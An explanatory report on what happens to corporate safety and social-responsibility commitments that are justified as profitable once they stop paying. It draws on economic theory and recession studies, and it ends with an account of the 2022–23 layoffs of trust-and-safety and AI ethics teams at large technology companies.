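# What happens to safety commitments justified as profitable once the business case reverses

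## The business case for safety and how it can reverse

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) usually means what companies do for workers, the public or the environment beyond what the law requires, such as inspecting a supplier's factory or cutting emissions that no regulator has capped. Companies may defend such a program with a moral reason, which applies whether or not the program pays for itself. They may also make the business case, which is the claim that a safety, ethics or climate program earns or saves the firm more than it costs.

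The business case became the dominant argument for corporate social responsibility during the 1990s. In "The Revival of Corporate Social Responsibility", the opening chapter of *The Market for Virtue* (Brookings, 2005), Berkeley political scientist David Vogel counted more than 1,000 corporations with codes of conduct and more than 2,000 that published reports on their social record. Vogel judged that they were interested mainly because they believed good citizenship is good business. AI developers have since taken up the argument. Anthropic, for example, speaks of a "race to the top", in which one lab's responsible practice pushes its rivals to copy it.

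Companies also turn these programs into commitments, which are public or internal undertakings to keep doing something even when it becomes inconvenient. A profit-seeking firm needs no promise to take a safety measure that pays, because it would take it anyway. The promise is tested only after a reversal, a change that makes the program cost the firm more than it brings in, because the firm then has a reason to break the promise for the first time.

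Economists call the general problem time inconsistency. A plan can look best when someone makes it, yet that person or a successor can later have good reason to drop it. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*, a primer written with economic policymakers in mind, reaches the standard conclusion that a promise isn't credible unless some institution or practice penalizes breaking it. The business case for safety imposes no such penalty and gives a company reason to keep its commitments only as long as they remain profitable.

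### How safety can pay

An article from Reuters Events, a business publisher, lists the standard rewards for responsible firms: capital from socially concerned investors, fewer boycotts, loyal customers and more motivated employees. Advertisers, courts and regulators also give firms business reasons to act responsibly.

Customers may prefer the safer or cleaner product. *Creating Shared Value* (Porter and Kramer, 2011, *Harvard Business Review*) puts General Electric's 2009 sales of Ecomagination, its environmental product line, at $18 billion. On platforms funded by advertising, the paying customers are advertisers, who do not want their brands to appear beside vile content. In March 2017, AT&T, Verizon and Johnson & Johnson pulled advertising from YouTube after reports that ads were running next to extremist videos. The withdrawals gave YouTube a financial reason to moderate content.

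Recruitment is an old example. In *A Friedman doctrine*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) imagined a large employer in a small town that spends money on local amenities. The firm may then attract better workers, pay lower wages and lose less to pilferage and sabotage. A firm's conduct can also attract investors, since some choose companies partly on social grounds. The United States had a handful of social mutual funds in the mid-1980s and more than 200 by 2005, according to the Brookings chapter.

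The remaining channels work by preventing losses. The 2010 blowout of BP's Macondo well, which destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, cost the company more than $60 billion in clean-up, penalties and compensation. That sum would have paid for many more precautions on drilling rigs. Firms also regulate themselves to avoid government regulation. American video-game publishers set up their own age-rating board in 1994, after senators threatened to create one by law.

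Most of this money depends on how outsiders react, so a firm earns it for the safety measures that outsiders notice, which may not be the ones that prevent the most harm. Avoided losses are also hard to defend to a manager looking for savings, because the cost of prevention appears in the budget every year, while the disasters it prevents are never seen.

### Whether profitable responsibility deserves the name

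Friedman did not count profitable spending as social responsibility. He argued that a corporate executive is an agent of the owners and should run the business as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. If "social responsibility" is more than rhetoric, it must mean acting against the owners' interest, for instance by spending more on pollution control than either the law or the firm's own interest requires. The executive is then spending other people's money, which Friedman compared to levying a tax without a vote. The small-town employer, by contrast, is making an ordinary investment and calling it responsibility to earn goodwill. Friedman called this "hypocritical window dressing" but could not get very indignant about it, since it served the owners.

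By Friedman's reasoning, a commitment that rests on the business case does not bind the firm. The firm should drop the program when it stops being profitable, and an executive who kept it going would wrong the shareholders. Friedman did allow exceptions for proprietors, who may spend their own money as they like, and for corporations whose owners set them up for a purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital or a school. Whether a promise can outlast its business case therefore depends a good deal on who owns the firm and what they want.

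Michael Porter, a Harvard professor of strategy, and Mark Kramer, a consultant, wanted to remove the conflict that Friedman described. They defined shared value as policies and practices that make a company more competitive while improving economic and social conditions in the communities where it operates. They wanted to increase total value rather than redistribute it. They argued that fair trade mostly redistributes money to farmers by paying more for the same crop. Early studies of cocoa growers in Côte d'Ivoire suggested that fair trade could raise incomes by 10 to 20 percent, while investment in better growing methods and local suppliers could raise them by more than 300 percent. Such investment would also benefit the buyer.

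Porter and Kramer also argued that conventional CSR programs are "hard to justify and maintain over the long run" because they serve mainly to protect a firm's reputation and have little to do with its business. Where social benefit lies close to the core of the business, the company gains most and can "sustain its commitment over time". This is plausible, since a program that brings in revenue has defenders in the sales department as well as in the ethics office. But Porter and Kramer conceded that shared value cannot solve every social problem, and their argument gives no reason to expect a program to survive once profit and social benefit no longer overlap.

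Vogel tried to measure the overlap between responsibility and profit, and found it modest. The market for virtue consists of consumers, employees and investors who care about responsibility, and activists who can embarrass a famous brand. It rewards companies that have built their appeal on responsibility and highly visible global companies that activists have targeted, but most firms fall into neither group. Responsible firms were neither more nor less profitable than others. The Brookings chapter describes corporate social responsibility as a niche strategy that makes sense "for some firms in some areas under some circumstances", usually where the cost stays low.

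Vogel thought that many managers sincerely want their companies to do good and that this affects what companies do. But competition limits how far they can go, so "CSR is sustainable only if virtue pays off". At a talk reported in Santa Clara University's *Corporate Social Responsibility*, he said that programs with no link to the business defeat themselves because people doubt the company's sincerity. One participant offered Cisco's Networking Academy as a better model, since it teaches students internet skills and also influences which equipment they later choose.

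*Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2010) separates three motives that are often grouped together as "responsibility", and each would end under different conditions. A firm may be giving up profit this year for more profit later, and it will stop when the later profit no longer looks likely. It may be doing good on behalf of customers, investors or employees who are willing to give up some money for the purpose, which the paper calls delegated philanthropy. Such a program can lose money in the narrow sense and still continue until those people are no longer willing to pay. Or directors and managers may be following their own consciences at the shareholders' expense. Friedman objected to this third case, which lasts only as long as those insiders keep their jobs and their freedom of action.

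Paul O'Neill, who ran the aluminium company Alcoa from 1987 and later became US Treasury secretary, refused to make the business case for safety even though it was available. In a speech covered by the workplace-safety magazine ISHN in *Treasury chief gets blunt about safety* (2001), he recalled telling the finance staff that anyone who tried to calculate the savings from safety would lose their job. He feared that employees would come to see safety as a management scheme to save money. He also rejected the idea that a firm could reach a point of diminishing returns and declare that it could not afford to get better. A business case implies such a point, because firms make the cheap improvements first and the later ones cost more than they save.

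Alcoa's rate of injuries causing at least one lost workday fell from 1.86 per 100 workers in 1987 to 0.14 in early 2001. O'Neill told AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, that money was not the focus, but added that Alcoa's market value had risen from $4 billion to $36 billion over the same period. The case gives some support to justifying safety on moral grounds, but because Alcoa prospered throughout, it doesn't show whether the rule would have held through a decade in which safety and profit conflicted.

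### What reverses a business case

A rise in the cost of capital can by itself reverse the business case for safety. Firms usually pay for safety measures long before they see the benefits, so the value of a measure depends on the return a firm must earn on its money. Suppose a company can spend $10 million today to avoid an expected loss of $13 million in five years. If its capital costs 3 percent a year, avoiding that loss is worth about $11.2 million today, and the measure is profitable. If the cost of capital rises to 8 percent while the danger stays the same, avoiding the loss is worth only about $8.8 million, and the measure is no longer profitable.

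Falling revenue can reverse the business case more directly. Benefits that depend on sales shrink, and a firm short of cash may be unable to wait for a return it still expects. In *Why we can't rely on corporations to save us from climate change*, the Australian business scholars Christopher Wright and Daniel Nyberg (2018) describe five large companies that had taken a lead on climate change, which they followed from 2005 to 2015. Executives first presented climate action as a business opportunity, and managers then backed it with figures on energy saved, staff satisfaction and green sales. Later the companies wound the programs back. A senior manager at an insurer whose finances had worsened remembered the climate work as "a nice thing to have in good times".

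That comes close to describing the whole problem, though five companies without a comparison group are not enough to settle it. Wright and Nyberg chose leaders who had used the language of opportunity, so their cases cannot show whether programs defended on moral grounds would have lasted longer in the same firms.

A rival can also reverse the business case for safety by not spending on it. Friedman expected customers and employees to leave a scrupulous firm for less scrupulous ones, and Vogel likewise saw plenty of room in the market for irresponsible competitors. How much this hurts the safer firm depends on whether buyers can tell that its product is safer, because if they can't, a higher price puts it at a disadvantage.

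The business case can also reverse when the government or owner changes. A firm that behaves well to forestall a law loses that benefit when a new government makes the law unlikely, and a position that once won goodwill may start to look partisan. The bank in Wright and Nyberg's study worried about this during Australia's fight over carbon pricing. Friedman foresaw a sequence in which responsible spending lowers profits and the share price, buyers take over the company at the lower price, and they fire the executive who did the spending. A new chief executive can have the same effect without a takeover, as in the Australian firms, where new chief executives arrived with "back to basics" strategies.

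The least visible cause is a more profitable use for the same engineers or money, because the safety program may still bring in more than the firm spends on it. The business case reverses once the firm counts the earnings it forgoes by keeping the program. This can happen when a firm is doing well, since success can also create more profitable alternatives.

### How companies withdraw

A company that no longer wants to keep a commitment has several ways out, and it can combine them.

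- Open repeal: the company announces that the policy has ended.
- Rewording: the commitment survives in a weaker or vaguer form. The Australian companies folded their climate initiatives into broader "sustainability" and "resilience" programs.
- A missed deadline: the date passes and the company has not done what it promised.
- Loss of staff or budget: the policy stays in force, but the people who carried it out are gone. Scholars of organisations call the resulting gap between paper and practice decoupling.
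- Silence: the company stops mentioning the commitment.

Companies often don't disclose what happened to their climate targets. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) traced 1,041 companies whose emissions targets expired in 2020. Of these, 633 met their targets, 88 failed, and 320, almost a third, never disclosed the outcome. Where the undisclosed targets were absolute, the companies' own emissions data indicated that 63 percent of those companies would have missed them. Not every dropped target was a retreat, since some firms had moved on to more ambitious targets with later dates, but the two can be hard to tell apart. Finnair's financial statements did not mention its 2020 target when that year came, and the airline replaced it with new goals for 2025 and 2045, according to *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and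 Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025).

Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals after companies missed their targets, although announcing the targets had improved their ratings and press coverage. Only 26 of the 88 companies that missed their targets acknowledged it in a sustainability report. The media covered three of the 88, all of which had acknowledged the failure. Two of the three, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, had the failure mentioned in a headline, and their shares then fell by 5.8 and 4.2 percent relative to the returns predicted from the market. Two companies prove little, but a firm that wants to leave a commitment has a clear incentive to say nothing. Counts of open repeals will therefore understate how often companies withdraw. The study does not establish why each target lapsed,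 so it is evidence about the consequences of withdrawal, not about how often a reversed business case causes it.

A profit justification could make a commitment more durable, less durable, or neither. Porter and Kramer would say more durable, because a profitable program has a budget and allies. O'Neill's rule at Alcoa suggests less durable, since telling staff that a program exists because it pays also implies that they should stop when it no longer does. If Vogel is right that responsibility lasts only where it pays, the stated justification may make no difference, because cost will decide in either case. These answers are hard to separate in practice because companies make the business case most readily for programs that really do pay, and those would tend to last longer whatever anyone said about them. A fair test has to compare commitments that have all stopped paying, some defended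 on profit and others on moral grounds.

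## When a firm keeps a commitment that no longer pays

A firm can keep a safety program that has started to lose money. Dropping the program also costs money, and the people in charge may accept some loss because they think the program is right. Whether the commitment survives depends on how the program's losses compare with the cost of dropping it and the loss those people will accept.

### The calculation

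Let C be the yearly cost of a commitment to the firm and B its yearly benefit, including the losses it prevents. While B is larger than C, the business case holds and the firm has nothing to decide. After a reversal, C is larger than B, and the firm loses C − B, the shortfall, each year it keeps the commitment.

A future loss matters less to the firm than the same loss today, so the firm discounts it at a yearly rate r, roughly the return it could earn on the money elsewhere. A loss of $1 next year counts as 1/(1 + r) dollars today, a loss of $1 the year after as 1/(1 + r)², and so on. If the firm loses $1 every year forever, these amounts add up to 1/r dollars. A permanent shortfall of C − B a year is therefore equivalent to losing (C − B)/r today.

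The firm compares this with its exit cost, X, which is the total it would lose from fines, lawsuits, departing customers and staff, and damage to its reputation if it withdrew. If it cares only about money, it keeps the commitment as long as (C − B)/r is no larger than X.

Some decision-makers will also accept a loss for moral reasons. Let M be the largest yearly sum they will forgo on those grounds. Only the part of the shortfall above M then counts against the commitment, and the firm keeps it if

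(C − B − M)/r ≤ X

M covers only what owners and managers give up. B already includes the extra that customers pay for a responsibly made product, and C is lower when employees accept less pay to do work they believe in.

Suppose a company spends $40 million a year on a safety program that brings in $60 million a year. Then the benefit falls to $25 million, so the program loses $15 million a year. Withdrawing would cost $50 million at once, and the discount rate is 10 percent. If the change is permanent and nobody in charge has a moral reason to keep the program, the present value of the losses is $15 million divided by 0.10, or $150 million. That is three times the cost of withdrawing, so the company withdraws.

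If the company expects only two bad years, the present value of the shortfall is $15 million/1.1 plus $15 million/1.21, or about $26 million, and the company keeps the commitment. It would also keep the commitment if it expected four bad years, at about $48 million, but not five, at about $57 million. Nobody knows in the first bad year how many will follow, so two companies with identical accounts can reach opposite decisions because their managers make different forecasts.

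Now suppose the change is permanent but the owners will give up $11 million a year for moral reasons. That leaves a shortfall of $4 million a year, which has a present value of $40 million at 10 percent. The company stays because leaving would cost $50 million. Neither the exit cost nor the owners' $11 million would have been enough alone, since the exit cost offsets a shortfall of only $5 million a year. A modest moral reason can therefore keep a firm in a program that is also expensive to leave.

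A company can also withdraw partially, and each way of withdrawing has its own exit cost. Take the company that expects two bad years and will not pay $50 million to escape a $26 million loss. It might still dismiss part of the safety staff without announcing it, saving $10 million in each of the two years and risking only $5 million in bad publicity. The saving is worth about $17 million, which exceeds the risk, so the company dismisses the staff. This is decoupling, and it follows from the same calculation that kept the company from withdrawing openly.

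### How profit can enforce a promise

Customers impose part of the exit cost, and under some conditions that part is enough to make a firm keep its commitment. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models a firm that promises high quality to buyers who cannot check it before they pay. No court enforces the promise in this model, and the managers "place no value on honesty per se". The firm can always profit quickly by selling the cheapest version at the full price.

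If competition pushes the price of a high-quality product down to its cost, the firm has no future profit to lose, so it cheats by cutting quality. Buyers foresee this and will pay only for the minimum quality they can verify. High quality is therefore available only at a price above its cost. This premium gives the firm future profits that it loses if it cheats, because buyers tell one another and all stop buying from it. Klein and Leffler likened the premium to "protection money" that consumers pay. The firm keeps its promise as long as the present value of future premiums exceeds the one-time gain from cutting quality.

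Suppose the premium is $10 million a year and the firm could save $60 million once by cutting quality. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the future premiums are worth $100 million, so the firm keeps its promise. At 20 percent, they are worth only $50 million, so the firm breaks it.

High premiums attract new firms, which cannot win customers with a lower price because buyers would take it as a sign of poor quality. They compete instead by spending on things that have no value outside the firm, such as advertising, a logo or a lavish storefront. A firm that cheats loses the value of this spending, so the spending works like collateral on a loan. On this view, an expensive advertisement can reassure buyers even if it contains no information about the product, because it shows that the firm has something to lose.

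This is the best argument that profit can make a firm keep a promise, and it requires no goodwill. But it assumes that every buyer hears about the cheating before the next purchase. In the example, the threat of losing $100 million deters the firm from saving $60 million only if the chance of discovery is above 60 percent. The press reported hardly any of the missed climate targets that Jiang and colleagues traced. Delay also weakens the threat. Even at a 10 percent discount rate, cutting quality would be profitable if buyers took six years to find out, because the lost premiums would be worth about $56 million today. Many safety measures guard against rare accidents, so a cut can go unnoticed for more than six years.

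In the model, poor quality harms the buyers themselves. When a product endangers other people instead, such as the neighbors of a chemical plant, its customers have less reason to pay a premium for safety or to leave when the firm cuts back on it.

The mechanism also fails if everyone knows when the firm will close. In the final period, the firm has no future sales to lose by cutting quality, so buyers will not pay for quality then. The firm therefore has nothing to lose by cutting quality in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Klein and Leffler noted that an uncertain closing date need not have this effect. Still, a firm that expects to fail soon has little future income to lose, and bad times can put it in that position just as its safety program stops being profitable.

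The most serious limit for a commitment that no longer pays is that the premium is part of the business case. If customers lose interest in safety, B falls, and so does the number of customers who would leave if the firm withdrew. Suppose such customers accounted for $30 million of the $50 million exit cost in the earlier example. Once they stop caring, the exit cost falls to $20 million. Even the owners willing to give up $11 million a year will then withdraw, because the remaining loss is worth $40 million, which is more than the exit cost. Rising costs do not have this second effect, since customers care as much as before. Profit therefore protects a commitment better against a sudden temptation to break it than against a change in what customers want.

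A higher discount rate has opposite effects in the two calculations. In Klein and Leffler's case, a high rate encourages the firm to break its promise, because the gain comes at once and the loss comes later. In the survival formula, the firm pays the exit cost at once and escapes the shortfall over many years, so a high rate encourages it to stay. At 30 percent, the permanent $15 million shortfall is worth exactly $50 million, and even a company with no moral reason to stay would have no financial reason to leave. Actual exit costs are partly immediate, such as severance pay, and partly slow, such as a worse reputation among recruits. A high rate can therefore stop a company from starting a safety program and yet leave an existing one in place. But a company that has run out of cash may have to save the $15 million this year, even if leaving loses money in the long run.

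### Whether the stated reason changes the outcome

The formula does not include the reason a company gave for its commitment. Two companies with the same figures will therefore make the same decision, even if one told the public that safety is profitable and the other that safety is right. The stated reason matters only if it changes the exit cost, how much money decision-makers are willing to forgo, or their estimates of costs and benefits.

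A moral justification could make a safety commitment harder to drop. A company that has described a program as a duty may face more anger when it ends the program, and it may have hired people who will resign over the decision. A company that has always described the program as an investment can defend ending it more easily, since few people expect a business to keep an investment that loses money. The difference would be small if the public had never believed the moral language.

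The wording of the justification could also change M, the sum that decision-makers will forgo to keep the commitment. Paul O'Neill avoided the profit argument at Alcoa for a similar reason, and experiments on moral motives test whether people respond as he feared. But a profit argument may also win over executives who would never have approved the program on moral grounds. Their M is zero however the program is justified, and without the business case the program would not have existed.

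Managers must also estimate B, and they can be wrong by a lot, because much of it is savings from accidents that did not happen. If the managers in the example believe that the program still brings in $36 million a year rather than $25 million, they see a yearly shortfall of $4 million, worth $40 million, and keep the program. Overestimating B by $11 million has the same effect as the owners being willing to give up $11 million a year for reasons of conscience. An outsider who sees only that the company kept the program cannot tell whether it did so out of conscience or by mistake.

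Making the business case usually requires figures. They help defend the budget while they are favorable, but after a reversal they show how much the program loses. O'Neill's ban on such figures would have made a reversal harder to notice, but it would also have left a later chief executive with less evidence that the program was worth keeping.

Companies also change their wording when the economy worsens. Green and Peloza (2015), in *How did the recession change the communication of corporate social responsibility activities?*, found that advertising about social responsibility shifted sharply toward customers' own interests, such as saving money through energy efficiency. Such advertising appeals to the customer's finances rather than the firm's, and it may keep B from falling. The shift also complicates any comparison of profit-based and moral commitments. If a company adopts the language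 of self-interest after its program gets into trouble, that language will be associated with failure without having caused it.

### What companies cut in the 2008–09 recession

Recessions offer a partial test of the calculation because they reduce revenue at thousands of companies at once. The test is only partial because a company that expects a recovery may keep a losing program for financial reasons alone, like the company that expected two bad years.

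*Managing Responsibly in Tough Economic Times* (Bansal, Jiang and Jung, 2015) followed 1,666 US companies from 2003 to 2009 and divided their CSR activities into tactical and strategic ones. Tactical activities are short-term transactions that use few resources, while strategic activities are long-term, take large resources and require significant changes to the organization. *The Subtleties of CSR in Hard Times*, in the magazine strategy+business, gives one-time charitable donations as the usual tactical case. Its strategic examples are reworking a supply chain and rewriting personnel rules to support workers' rights.

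Companies cut both kinds of activity during the recession, but they cut strategic activities less. Companies with stronger finances made smaller cuts, and the difference was larger for strategic activities. That fits the point about cash, since only a company with money in hand can wait for a long-term program to pay again. There were exceptions, such as Intel. Its share price fell 42 percent in 2008, yet it announced a $100 million pledge to education programs shortly before it reported its fourth-quarter losses.

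The result fits Porter and Kramer's expectation that programs close to the core of a business would last, but strategic programs may have lasted for either of two reasons. Barnett, Darnall and Husted (2014) mention both in *Sustainability Strategy in Constrained Economic Times*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried the study: strategic activities promise more value over time, and their complexity makes them harder to remove. In the formula, the first reason is a higher B and the second a higher X. Bansal and colleagues stressed that strategic activities are often routine parts of how a company works.

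The study's definition of "strategic" does not mention survival, so the finding is not true by definition. It is nearly so, though, because a program that required large changes to set up will usually require large changes to dismantle. A company might keep such a program for years after it becomes unprofitable because removing it is too much trouble. The study shows that deeply built-in programs last longer, but not that profitable ones do.

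Some surviving programs may never have stopped paying. Sardashti, Bhattacharya and Good found that customers perceived well-known US brands as more valuable when the companies practiced CSR during recessions. They suggest that charitable spending in hard times signals quality. DesJardine, Bansal and Yang (2017), in *Bouncing Back*, studied 963 US companies in the 2008 crisis and found that strategic social and environmental practices contributed more to resilience than tactical ones. If the benefit rose or held steady while sales fell, a company that kept its program was following the business case, and we can't infer from its decision what it would do after a reversal.

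*Strategic management during the financial crisis* (Flammer and Ioannou, 2021) compares companies that the crisis hit with similar companies that it hit less hard. The price of credit jumped in August 2007, when the market for mortgage-backed securities collapsed. In the study, 382 companies had long-term debt that came due in the six months before the jump and could refinance on the old terms, while 288 had debt that came due in the six months after and could not. The companies had agreed to these dates long before, so which group a company fell into was largely luck. Borrowing costs for the second group rose from 5.8 to 9.8 percent, which took about 6 percent of their yearly profits.

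Between 2007 and 2009 the unlucky companies cut their workforce by 2.3 percent relative to the others, and cut yearly capital spending by an amount equal to 2.1 percent of their plant and equipment. Their research spending and CSR did not change measurably. CSR was measured by the number of social and environmental strengths a ratings firm credited to each company, which averaged about 1.7 for the unlucky group. The estimated effect of expensive credit was a fall of 0.013, and the margin of error makes an average fall of more than about 0.14 unlikely. CSR held up even at the companies with the most debt to refinance, where the extra interest took about 18 percent of profits.

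Companies that sell to other businesses did cut their CSR. Expensive credit lowered their score by about 0.12 points, or one CSR strength lost for every eight companies. That change was 0.164 points worse than the change for companies that sell to consumers. Consumers respond more to a company's social record than purchasing departments do, so CSR probably earns less for business suppliers. When the cost of capital rises, the programs with the lowest returns are the first to earn less than that cost.

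This split avoids the problem with the word "strategic". Flammer and Ioannou took their list of business-to-business industries from earlier research on how customers respond to corporate giving, so the list does not depend on how hard a program was to remove. The split provides the best evidence from the recession that the size of the benefit helps determine which programs companies cut. But that evidence is one comparison within about 500 companies, and a gap at least that large would appear 3.4 percent of the time if there were no true difference. The study also relies on ratings, an indirect measure, because companies do not report CSR spending separately. A company could halve a program's budget and keep its rating, so the study would miss much of the quiet cutting one would expect from the calculation.

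Flammer and Ioannou's finding that CSR held steady is compatible with the cuts that Bansal and colleagues observed. Bansal and colleagues looked at the recession as a whole, while Flammer and Ioannou isolated the effect of expensive credit. Both groups in their comparison went through the recession, so any cut that both made because of falling demand cancels out.

Harrison and Berman (2016), in *Corporate Social Performance and Economic Cycles*, separately counted the good programs and the problems of 837 US companies from 1995 to 2009. In years of slow growth, companies added programs in areas such as diversity, employee relations and the environment, then cut back when the economy picked up. Problems such as product safety failures, pollution and disputes with employees also increased in slow years. A company that did both would have looked more responsible in its annual report while becoming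 more dangerous to its customers or workers.

The survival formula can account for this combination if exit costs are high for visible programs and low for routine precautions. A company that closes a well-known program invites criticism, but few outsiders notice when it inspects its equipment less often. The fall in good programs during booms is harder to explain, though growing companies may have had more profitable uses for the money.

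Not all of the problems reflect neglect of safety, since the ratings count layoffs as a problem and layoffs rise in any downturn. National growth is also the same for every company in a given year, so the study has only 15 years of economic variation, however many companies it includes. Still, it suggests that companies may keep visible programs while saving money on precautions people can't see, a risk that a single score for responsibility would hide.

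## Trust-and-safety and AI ethics teams in the 2022–23 layoffs

A company's responsibility rating can stay the same while the company cuts the staff who do that work. Such cuts are easier to trace in the technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023, because reporters and dismissed employees named the teams that lost people and sometimes said how many. Many of these people worked in trust and safety, writing and enforcing a platform's rules against abuse, fraud and dangerous content. Others worked on responsible AI teams, also called AI ethics teams, which assess the harm a company's AI products could do.

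### How the teams came to be funded

The auction site eBay was using the term "trust and safety" by about 1999. It had an obvious reason to pay for the work, since people will not buy from strangers who may never ship the goods. Social networks had a weaker reason, because a US law, Section 230, shields them from most liability for what users post. In early 2009, Twitter had two people dealing with spam and abuse.

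Danielle Citron, a law professor who advised Twitter and Facebook at the time, says companies began spending serious money on trust and safety around 2014. Harassment of women in the video-game industry and the theft of celebrities' nude photographs had reached the national press, and advertisers objected to appearing next to rape threats. Citron told Jackson (2025), in *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future*, that it would be nice to credit the companies' good hearts, but market pressure made the difference.

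Trust-and-safety teams expanded again after the 2016 US election. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation, had used Facebook pages to reach more than 100 million Americans. Jeff Allen, then a data scientist at Facebook, told Jackson that the company afterwards had every product team set up an "integrity" team to look for such abuse. Other companies hired specialists in election safety, misinformation and extremism, and some formed AI ethics teams, according to *‘It’s an especially bad time’* (Duffy, 2023). *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) cites an estimate by the profession's trade association that more than 100,000 people now work in trust and safety worldwide.

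These teams also helped keep legislation away. *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (Citron and Waldman, 2026) recounts how US technology companies resisted laws on online abuse for decades by pointing to their moderation staff and safety features.

Staff pressure worked mostly through the other two. Allen recalled that employees would warn about a problem for a year without success, then use the bad press it eventually caused to win attention. People who did the work for moral reasons therefore got their funding through the business case, and depended on executives continuing to believe it.

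### What changed in 2022

Central banks raised interest rates to fight inflation. Neowin's *Meta layoffs affected the teams that were fighting fake news on Facebook* connects Meta's cuts to higher rates that left consumers with less to spend and made the company's spending harder to justify. Profit at Alphabet, Google's parent, fell 26 percent to $13.9 billion in the third quarter of 2022, although revenue grew 6 percent, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. In November the investment firm TCI wrote to Alphabet demanding lower costs and singled out the "Other Bets" segment, which includes self-driving cars and was losing an estimated $6 billion a year.

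Meta cut 13 percent of its staff that month. An analyst quoted in IBKR Campus' *Advertisers turn up the heat on Twitter* called this a significant change of strategy for a company that had prided itself on "large trust and safety teams". Meta still planned to spend $34–37 billion on capital projects in 2023, and it expected much larger losses from Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division. It could have afforded its safety staff, but investors now wanted it to save more, and its spending priorities had changed.

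The teams' benefits were also in doubt. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, told Duffy that years of hiring had not ended criticism of the platforms, and that executives like Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg come to ask, "is this worth the investment?" The threat of regulation had also weakened, because Congress had held many hearings but passed few new rules.

### What each company cut

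Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022. On November 4 the company laid off half of its roughly 7,500 employees. Yoel Roth, its head of safety and integrity, said that the trust and safety team had lost 15 percent of its staff (Dang, 2022, *Twitter says 50% of staff laid off*). Musk tweeted that the commitment to content moderation remained "absolutely unchanged". He also reported a "massive drop in revenue" and blamed civil rights groups, which were worried about moderation after the layoffs and had pressed advertisers to leave. General Motors and General Mills had already stopped advertising.

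In January 2023, Twitter cut at least a dozen more trust and safety staff in Dublin and Singapore. Wagner (2023), in *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety*, reported that they included the head of site integrity for Asia and the Pacific, and that Twitter had also cut staff working on misinformation policy, appeals and state media. Ella Irwin, who had taken over trust and safety, disputed part of this account, saying that Twitter had added appeals staff, merged teams that did not need two leaders, and cut roles in areas without enough "volume" to justify them.

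According to AdExchanger (2023), Twitter's ethical AI team, which had earlier corrected an image-cropping algorithm that appeared to favor white faces, went from 17 people to one. Musk removed the team days before the main layoffs. Bove (2023) recounts in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* that its members had expected this and hurried to publish months of research before he took over.

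Meta began earlier, dissolving its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, two months before its first mass layoff. The team's roughly two dozen engineers and ethicists had examined the ethics and civil rights effects of Meta's products. Meta told Bove that most of them had stayed and now worked directly with product teams. India TV (2023) reported that in the spring of 2023 Meta dismissed most of a team of about 50 that worked on misinformation and moved the rest into other trust and safety teams. AdExchanger, summarizing a CNBC investigation, also lists cuts of 16 people from Instagram's well-being group, more than 100 who worked on platform integrity and 200 content moderators. The moderators may have been employed by a Meta contractor in Africa, which announced 200 moderation job cuts in January 2023.

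Meta also canceled a tool that would have let outside fact-checkers place comments at the top of questionable articles on Facebook. Zuckerberg called 2023 the "Year of Efficiency" and wanted a higher ratio of engineers to other employees. A company spokesperson said Meta continued to invest in protecting its community.

Alphabet announced in January 2023 that it would cut 12,000 jobs, about 6 percent of its workforce (Fortune, 2023). Within weeks Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools and studies "threats to open societies", had reportedly lost at least a third of its staff, according to PYMNTS's *US Tech Layoffs Shrink ‘Trust & Safety’ Teams Endangering Compliance* (2023). Alphabet did not comment on Jigsaw. The Financial Times reported in *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns* (reposted by Creatori di Futuro) that Google had also laid off some of its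 responsible AI staff. Google refused to say how many, and its spokesperson told Bove that the claims were "inaccurate" and that the company was still investing in those teams.

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its peak in 2020. A reorganization in October 2022 left about seven, and on March 6, 2023 the company told them on a video call that it was eliminating the team. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes from a recording of a meeting after the reorganization. Corporate vice president John Montgomery told staff that pressure from the chief executive and the chief technology officer to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very very high", and that much of the team would therefore move elsewhere. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined.

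Microsoft publicly attributed its 10,000 layoffs to the economic downturn and "changing customer priorities" (IBTimes, *Microsoft Axes AI Ethics And Society Team As Part Of Mass Layoffs*, 2023). It told the Financial Times that closing its AI ethics and society team had eliminated fewer than 10 jobs and that hundreds of people still worked on responsible AI.

Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming platform, cut its ethical AI team in March 2023 and made every team building AI products responsible for bias in its own work, according to the Financial Times' source. It also dismissed some other trust and safety staff. Twitch did not say how many of these employees it cut or why it chose these teams. A former employee told Duffy that the company had recently outsourced more of its handling of user reports, which may have made it comfortable with a smaller staff.

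### Whether safety teams lost more than everyone else

The simplest way to tell whether executives singled out a team is to compare the share of staff it lost with the share the whole company lost. The company-wide figures below for Meta and Microsoft are approximate shares of their workforces before the layoffs.

| Team | Loss in the team | Loss in the company | Source for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
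| Twitter trust and safety, November 2022 | 15% | 50% | Dang |
| Twitter ethical AI | 16 of 17 people | 50% | AdExchanger |
| Google's Jigsaw | at least a third | 6% | PYMNTS |
| Meta misinformation team | most of about 50 | about a quarter, over all rounds | India TV |
| Microsoft ethics and society | all of the last 7 or so | under 5% | Platformer |
| Twitch ethical AI | whole team | not comparable | Financial Times |

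The small specialist teams lost a far larger share of their staff than their companies did, while Twitter's large trust and safety department lost a far smaller share. Blackwell gives a higher figure for that department, nearly a third, drawing partly on a 2024 report by Australia's online safety regulator that probably counts later departures. Even that is a smaller share than Twitter lost overall, since about 5,000 of its 7,500 employees had gone by January 2023. The department's engineers fared worse than the company. Twitter dismissed 80 percent of them, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety*.

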